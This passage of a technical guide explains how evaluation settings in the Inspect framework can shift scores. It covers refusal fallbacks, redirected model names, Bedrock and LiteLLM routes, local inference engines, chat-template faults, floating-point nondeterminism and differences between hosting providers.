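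If an evaluator turns refusals into errors with `fail_on_refusal`, Inspect's normal error handling stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal. Adding `--no-fail-on-error` lets the other samples finish. An evaluator can also apply `fail_on_refusal` to the model under test but not to the grader.

### When a second model answers

Anthropic's API can also pass a declined request to another Claude model, which Inspect supports through `fallback_models`. For example, running Claude Fable 5 with `--fallback-models claude-opus-4-8` lets Opus 4.8 answer the requests that Fable 5 declines.

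Inspect accepts up to three fallback models, but Anthropic restricts the choices for each model. For example, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for Fable 5, but only Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 5.5. Fallbacks don't work in batch mode or when another cloud company hosts the model.

Suppose Fable 5 declines 20 of 100 security tasks and solves 60 of the remaining 80, and Opus 4.8 then solves 10 of the 20 declined tasks. The evaluator could report any of these scores:

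| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60% |
| Let Opus 4.8 answer | 70% |
| Leave them out | 75% |

The 70% is a fair estimate of what a customer with this setup would get, but it isn't Fable 5's score. The 60% is what Fable 5 achieves with its classifiers on. The 75% may not reflect its ability, because the declined tasks could be harder or easier than the rest.

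After a fallback from a declined request, Anthropic's API sends later turns of that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Anthropic identifies the conversation by a hash of its opening part, so an identical prompt in another epoch might go straight to the second model too. A classifier can also intervene partway through a streamed reply. The second model then continues from the text already written, so one answer can contain text from both models.

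According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model served each generation and counts the fallbacks in each sample, so an evaluator can separate the affected samples. If the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so the same evaluation could score lower when traffic is heavy.

### Names that change their meaning

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek retired the model behind the name `deepseek-v4-flash`. Requests with that name still work, but they now go to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in a new architecture family and reports better benchmark results for it than for V4 Pro. Logs from an August run and an October run can therefore show the same model name even though the runs tested different models, and the scores can differ as a result. UK AISI's documentation warns about this.

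Using the current name, `deepseek-flash`, doesn't fully solve the problem. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that writes about model hosting, reports that DeepSeek released a new version of V4.1 Flash on 17 October with higher coding and agent scores. Evaluators should record the date of each run as well as the model name.

Redirecting a model name can also change the model's default settings. Mistral's retired Magistral models always reasoned. Mistral now sends requests for them to Medium 3.5 or Small 4, which don't reason by default, so an old task may now run on a different model without reasoning. Perplexity's `sonar` used to search the web on every request, but the current API searches only if the task supplies a search tool. An old evaluation without one now tests what the model can recall without searching.

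### Three routes to Bedrock

Bedrock is Amazon's service for running many companies' models. Inspect reaches it in three ways, and the start of the model string determines which provider class translates the request:

| Model string begins | Intended models | Credentials | Differences to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bedrock/` | Models from several companies | AWS credentials | Reasoning controls vary by model family |
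| `anthropic/bedrock/` | Claude | AWS credentials | No fallback models, and an older computer-use tool |
| `openai/bedrock/` | OpenAI models | A Bedrock key, or a token made from AWS credentials | Pro mode has no effect |

The first two routes can both reach Claude, but the general `bedrock/` provider accepts only a token budget for Claude's reasoning, not an effort level. Claude 4.7 and later models no longer support token budgets, so there seems to be no way to control how much they reason through the general provider. The Anthropic route is the better choice because it uses the provider class written for Claude.

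Pro mode is an OpenAI setting that makes a model do more work on a hard question. Inspect passes it on for any OpenAI model. Bedrock accepts the setting but silently ignores it, according to OpenRouter, which sends pro requests only to hosts that apply it. An evaluator who turned on pro mode through `openai/bedrock/` could therefore publish a standard-mode score as a pro-mode score.

### Native provider classes or a gateway

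An organisation can run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that receives all its staff's model requests and forwards them. LiteLLM supports more than 100 models in OpenAI's format. It can switch to another host when one fails, track spending and set a budget for each project. Staff get keys to the proxy, so they don't need an account with every provider. The keys limit which models they can use. A proxy can also give testers access to an unreleased model under a codename.

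The drawback of using the LiteLLM proxy is that it adds a second translation. Inspect converts a task into a request for the proxy, and LiteLLM converts that request for the company that runs the model. Inspect's raw log contains only the first request, so if LiteLLM changes a setting, the evaluator needs the proxy's own records to see the change. For example, an operator can list the effort levels a model accepts, and LiteLLM then rounds other levels up by default. If the list contains `low` and `high` but not `medium`, LiteLLM changes a request for medium effort to high.

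Inspect has a dedicated provider for LiteLLM that corrects several known problems, including a low default output limit for Claude models. LiteLLM sets this limit to 4,096 tokens, which on most providers has to cover both the reasoning and the answer. A model could use nearly all of them on reasoning and return a truncated answer or none. Inspect sets the limit to at least 32,000 tokens, as it does when it calls Anthropic directly.

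Malformed tool calls from Gemini models are harder to detect because LiteLLM reports them as normal stops, although Google's API has a specific label for them. An agent loop treats a normal stop without a tool call as the end of the task, so one malformed call could end an attempt early. Inspect checks for replies that are empty or contain a tool call written as code. When it finds one, it asks the model to correct the call, up to three times, and records the number of malformed attempts.

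Inspect also restores the signatures that Gemini needs to continue its earlier reasoning. LiteLLM replaces these signatures with a placeholder if the name an administrator gave the model on the proxy doesn't contain "gemini". Google warns that the placeholder can make the model perform worse, so without Inspect's correction, the choice of name could lower an evaluation score.

These corrections depend on Inspect recognising the model behind the proxy, which it normally identifies from the proxy's model list. If the model goes by a codename, the operator should set `base_model` to the closest known model. Some differences remain even then. For instance, when a conversation grows too long for a Meta model, the sample ends with an error instead of the `model_length` stop reason.

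For comparisons between models, a native provider class is safer where one exists, because there is one fewer translation to check. A gateway makes sense for models that Inspect can't reach directly, or where an organisation needs central control of access and spending. A proxy such as LiteLLM needs security maintenance, since it holds every provider's API keys. LiteLLM published at least two security updates in April 2026. An evaluator who uses a proxy should record its version alongside Inspect's, because fixes to either can change results. One LiteLLM release started mapping Anthropic's refusals to `content_filter`, so refusal counts from before and after it may not match.

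## Running open-weight models on local engines and through hosts

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has to choose an inference engine, a number format for the weights and a text format for the prompt. Each choice can change the model's score. An evaluator can make these choices by running the model locally, or leave most of them to a hosting company.

### Four local routes

The table compares four ways to run models locally as of December 2026, based mainly on the UK AI Security Institute's provider documentation. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

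| | Hugging Face | vLLM | SGLang | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the engine | Inspect, inside its own process | Inspect or the evaluator, as a server | Inspect or the evaluator, as a server | The evaluator, before the run |
| Batching | Inspect groups up to 32 calls | Automatic, with up to 32 requests at once | Automatic, with up to 32 requests at once | Handled by Ollama |
| Chat template | The model's own, unless the evaluator replaces it or turns it off | The model's own, unless the evaluator replaces it or turns it off | Set on the server | Comes with the Ollama model |
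| Log probabilities | Not covered | Yes, including for the prompt | Not covered | Not covered |
| Activations | Yes, with `hidden_states=true` | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tool use | Not covered | Depends on the model and needs configuration | Depends on the model and needs configuration | Emulation available |

"Not covered" means that the provider documentation doesn't address the point, so it's worth doing a short trial before planning an evaluation around it.

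vLLM is generally much faster than Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which serves many purposes besides generating text. The main reason to choose Hugging Face is access to activations, which Inspect can write to the log. Its batches can be smaller than 32, because Inspect stops waiting if no new call arrives for two seconds.

A large model can take several minutes to load on vLLM. An evaluator who plans several runs can start the server once and give Inspect its address with `--model-base-url`. But Inspect keeps only one server entry per base model name. If a script compares full-precision Llama 3 8B on one server with a compressed version on another, and both use the same name, Inspect would send all the requests to the first server, and the two versions would appear to perform equally well. Running them as separate commands should avoid this.

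Sharing a server is useful for comparing fine-tuned variants. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. vLLM can load the base model once and apply different adapters to different requests:

```python
base = "vllm/Qwen/Qwen3-8B"
tuned = base + ":./my-lora"
eval("theory_of_mind.py", model=[base, tuned])
```

Both variants then run on the same engine with the same server settings, which removes two other possible causes of a difference in score. A server that the evaluator started must have LoRA enabled, and must either have the adapters already loaded or be allowed to load them during the run.

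Ollama's defaults need checking because a plain name such as `ollama/llama3.1` usually refers to a compressed version of the model, and Ollama may allow a shorter context than the model supports. These defaults have changed over time. The command `ollama show` displays the compression format, and `ollama ps` shows the context length of a loaded model.

### What the model reads and what Inspect scores

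A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. The chat template builds this sequence from the list of messages and adds markers that show where each message starts, who wrote it and where the model's reply should begin. Because the model learned these markers in training, a faulty template can make it perform much worse without raising an error.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a severe case. An engineer ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, but the vLLM server produced only 218. The engineer found three faults:

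- **A missing marker:** The prompt didn't include the marker that starts the model's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. Kimi's template had an option to add the marker, but vLLM didn't pass it on. For security, vLLM only passes options that the template code names explicitly.
- **Stray code in the prompt:** When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
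- **A strict parser:** vLLM expected tool-call labels such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and vLLM discarded the call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the server produced about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed. In some of them, the model called tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's API prevents this by restricting the model's output to the available tools, which vLLM couldn't do at the time.

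Errors can also arise after the model has answered. A reasoning parser separates a model's thinking from its final answer, and without one, vLLM may return both as a single text. If the thinking mentions option B before the model answers C, a scorer that takes the first letter it finds would record B. Inspect automatically recognises thinking between "think" tags. Otherwise, the evaluator has to name the right parser for the model, for example with `-M reasoning_parser=qwen3`.

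Thinking is turned on or off separately from the parser. For Qwen3, a template option called `enable_thinking` controls it. Some open-weight models have no adjustable effort levels, and UK AISI notes that `--reasoning-effort` does nothing for them. A comparison "at high effort" could therefore include a local model that the setting didn't affect.

### Base models and exact prompts

A base model has learned to continue text but has had no chat training, so chat markers may be unfamiliar to it. Setting `use_chat_template=false` turns off the chat template for Hugging Face and vLLM, but for vLLM only if Inspect starts the server. The separate `vllm-completions` provider takes a single user message and sends its text to the model unchanged. It can also help diagnose a faulty template. The engineer in the Kimi case found the missing marker by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it as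 raw text, which resolved most of the failures.

For even more control, an evaluator can send token IDs, the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Converting IDs to text and back can produce a different sequence, and sending the IDs directly avoids that:

```python
ChatMessageUser(
    content="Hello",
    metadata={"prompt_token_ids": token_ids},
)
```

The model receives only the token IDs, while the log and any model grader use the `content` text. If the text and the IDs don't match, the grader scores the answer against a prompt the model never received. vLLM doesn't add special tokens to a list of IDs, so the evaluator has to include any start marker the model needs.

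Some base-model evaluations measure how well the model predicts a given text, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. With `--prompt-logprobs 1`, vLLM returns the log probability the model assigned to each token of the prompt, and Inspect's `perplexity()` scorer calculates the score from these values. This doesn't work with streaming on.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

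At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. The same weights and prompt should then give the same answer every time, but they often don't, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of additions.

BF16, a common 16-bit format, rounds so coarsely that the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1.0 gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1.0 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The number of requests in a batch, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs can change the order in which an engine adds numbers.

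Such errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" in one run. In another, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", so it picked "have". Everything the model writes afterwards can differ.

The researchers ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on vLLM, using greedy decoding and 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For two of the models, the table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations, in percentage points. FP16 is a 16-bit format with finer rounding than BF16, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

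| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model reasons at length, so an early difference has more time to affect the answer. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the spread was about one point, even though more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's BF16 answers diverged somewhere.

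Using FP32 throughout nearly eliminates the variation but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Averaging over many random samples is usually more practical. In BF16, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's average AIME score across six setups was 1.7 points with 16 samples per question and 0.4 with 64. In FP32, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 0.7, so much of the remaining spread is probably sampling noise.

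On a shared server, other people's requests can affect the result too. Engines batch requests that arrive together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order of additions. Some engines can use GPU code that gives identical results regardless of the batch.

Another partial remedy is to recompute a model's final layer in FP32 whenever the leading tokens are nearly tied. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that this raised exact agreement between BF16 and FP16 outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more, and Inspect's local providers allow 32 requests at once by default.

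Quantization goes below these 16-bit formats, typically storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, so the model itself changes slightly. Differences between engines can also be large. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that security-test results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, sometimes differed by 10 points or more between `transformers` on one GPU and vLLM on another. Because both the engine and the GPU changed, the cause isn't clear.

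### One model name, many services

Hosts make all these choices for the evaluator and often don't disclose them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a model name is therefore too vague to identify what a customer is using. They propose the term "service object" for one model variant offered by one provider at one time, including its interface, context length, price, speed and reliability.

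The study's data come from AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. The sample covers October to December 2025 and 29 listed providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Context length varied between hosts of the same model, so a document that fits on one host can exceed the limit on another. The study doesn't publish the lengths.

Providers also varied in the API formats they supported. Among 18 providers, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's format for each tested model, while 3.6 supported Anthropic's. The format can affect scores as well as convenience. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found a 23-percentage-point difference on the agent benchmark tau-bench between its own API implementation and the standard Chat Completions format.

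Li and colleagues also found that some hosts reported errors misleadingly. Some returned HTTP code 200, which means success, with an empty reply or an error message inside. Inspect could treat an empty reply as the model's answer, which would probably score zero. Other hosts reported their own failures with code 400, which normally means the customer's request was invalid, so software may not resend it.

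The study estimates that routing cut the cost of Qwen3-32B requests by 37.8% compared with official prices, but it didn't check whether the hosts' answers were equally good. Several of its authors work for QingCheng.AI, the company behind AI Ping, and so have an interest in showing that routing is useful.

### Testing whether hosts run the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. An evaluator collects replies from a host and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt:

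```
distance = match(host, host) + match(copy, copy)
           - 2 × match(host, copy)
```

Here, `match` is the average number of positions at which two replies have the same character. If the host runs the same model, its replies should match the copy's about as often as they match each other, so the distance should be close to zero. The test can compare tokens instead of characters. In token-based trials with known changes, including quantization, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about 10 replies per prompt. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

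The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024, covering four Llama models. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine and still found that 11 of the 31 differed from Meta's original. Perplexity's services failed every test, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together AI's passed every test. The paper discloses that one author co-founded Together AI. These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about the companies' current services.

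A failed test doesn't necessarily mean a lower benchmark score. On a coding benchmark, the distance between services explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. A pass doesn't prove that two services behave the same, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this point after using the test on unofficial resellers of closed models. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as different from the official versions on two benchmarks.

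### How much scores differ between hosts

Epoch AI, a research group, ran several open-weight models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs per host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst. That gap is too large to be explained by noise of the size Epoch AI saw with a different model, gpt-oss, which scored between 74% and 80% with various prompts and temperatures and varied within that range even with the same setup.

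However, much of the gap may come from failed requests rather than worse answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. Some hosts hit rate limits, returned empty replies or cut answers off before the requested limit. Inspect retries without limit by default, so rate limits would mostly slow a run rather than lower its score. Cut-off answers would still count as wrong, so an evaluator should compare stop reasons and answer lengths between hosts. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss through OpenRouter, so its scores were the same at all three effort levels.

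Moonshot's tests make it easier to separate host effects from noise, because the company also ran its own API several times. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends hosts 4,000 requests and measures how well they agree with the official API on when to call a tool. It also checks whether the calls have a valid format. These are some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November. The agreement score combines precision and recall:

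| Service or engine | Agreement on when to call a tool | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API, repeated | 84% on average | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 76% |
| Together AI | At least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Even repeat runs of Moonshot's own API agreed only 84% of the time, so a host at 82% may be just as good. Groq and Nebius were well below the lowest repeat run, which scored 82.7%. The results for valid calls probably have a different explanation. Together AI and three other hosts scored about 72% to 73%, close to the unmodified open-source engines, which suggests these hosts didn't restrict the model's output to the available tools. Moonshot sells the API used as the standard here, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

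Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that now includes this test. The company traced many reports of unusual benchmark scores to incorrect temperature and sampling settings, so the first check is whether a host applies these settings correctly. Another uses long mathematical answers to detect quantization damage that short benchmarks can miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. An evaluator with less time can run a small benchmark twice on each host and use the difference between the two runs as a rough measure of noise.

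### Choosing a host through OpenRouter

OpenRouter can spread requests for one model across several hosts. In 2025, its default rule favoured cheaper hosts without recent outages. Inspect sends OpenRouter a session identifier for each sample, which keeps all the turns of that sample on one host. Different samples can still go to different hosts, so the final score may be an average over several hosts.

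To use only one host, an evaluator can name it and turn off fallbacks:

```
inspect eval arc.py --model openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k2-0905 \
    -M provider='{"order":["deepinfra"],"allow_fallbacks":false}'
```

If that host is unavailable, the request fails instead of moving to another one. The same argument can restrict the number format, as in `-M "provider={'quantizations': ['int8']}"`, but OpenRouter can still choose any host that offers it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted in August 2025 that even knowing a host's quantization may not be enough to predict how well its model performs. Fixing the host as well is therefore safer when comparing models.

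HF Inference Providers also chooses a host automatically. Adding a name to the end of the model string fixes the choice, as in `hf-inference-providers/openai/gpt-oss-120b:cerebras`.
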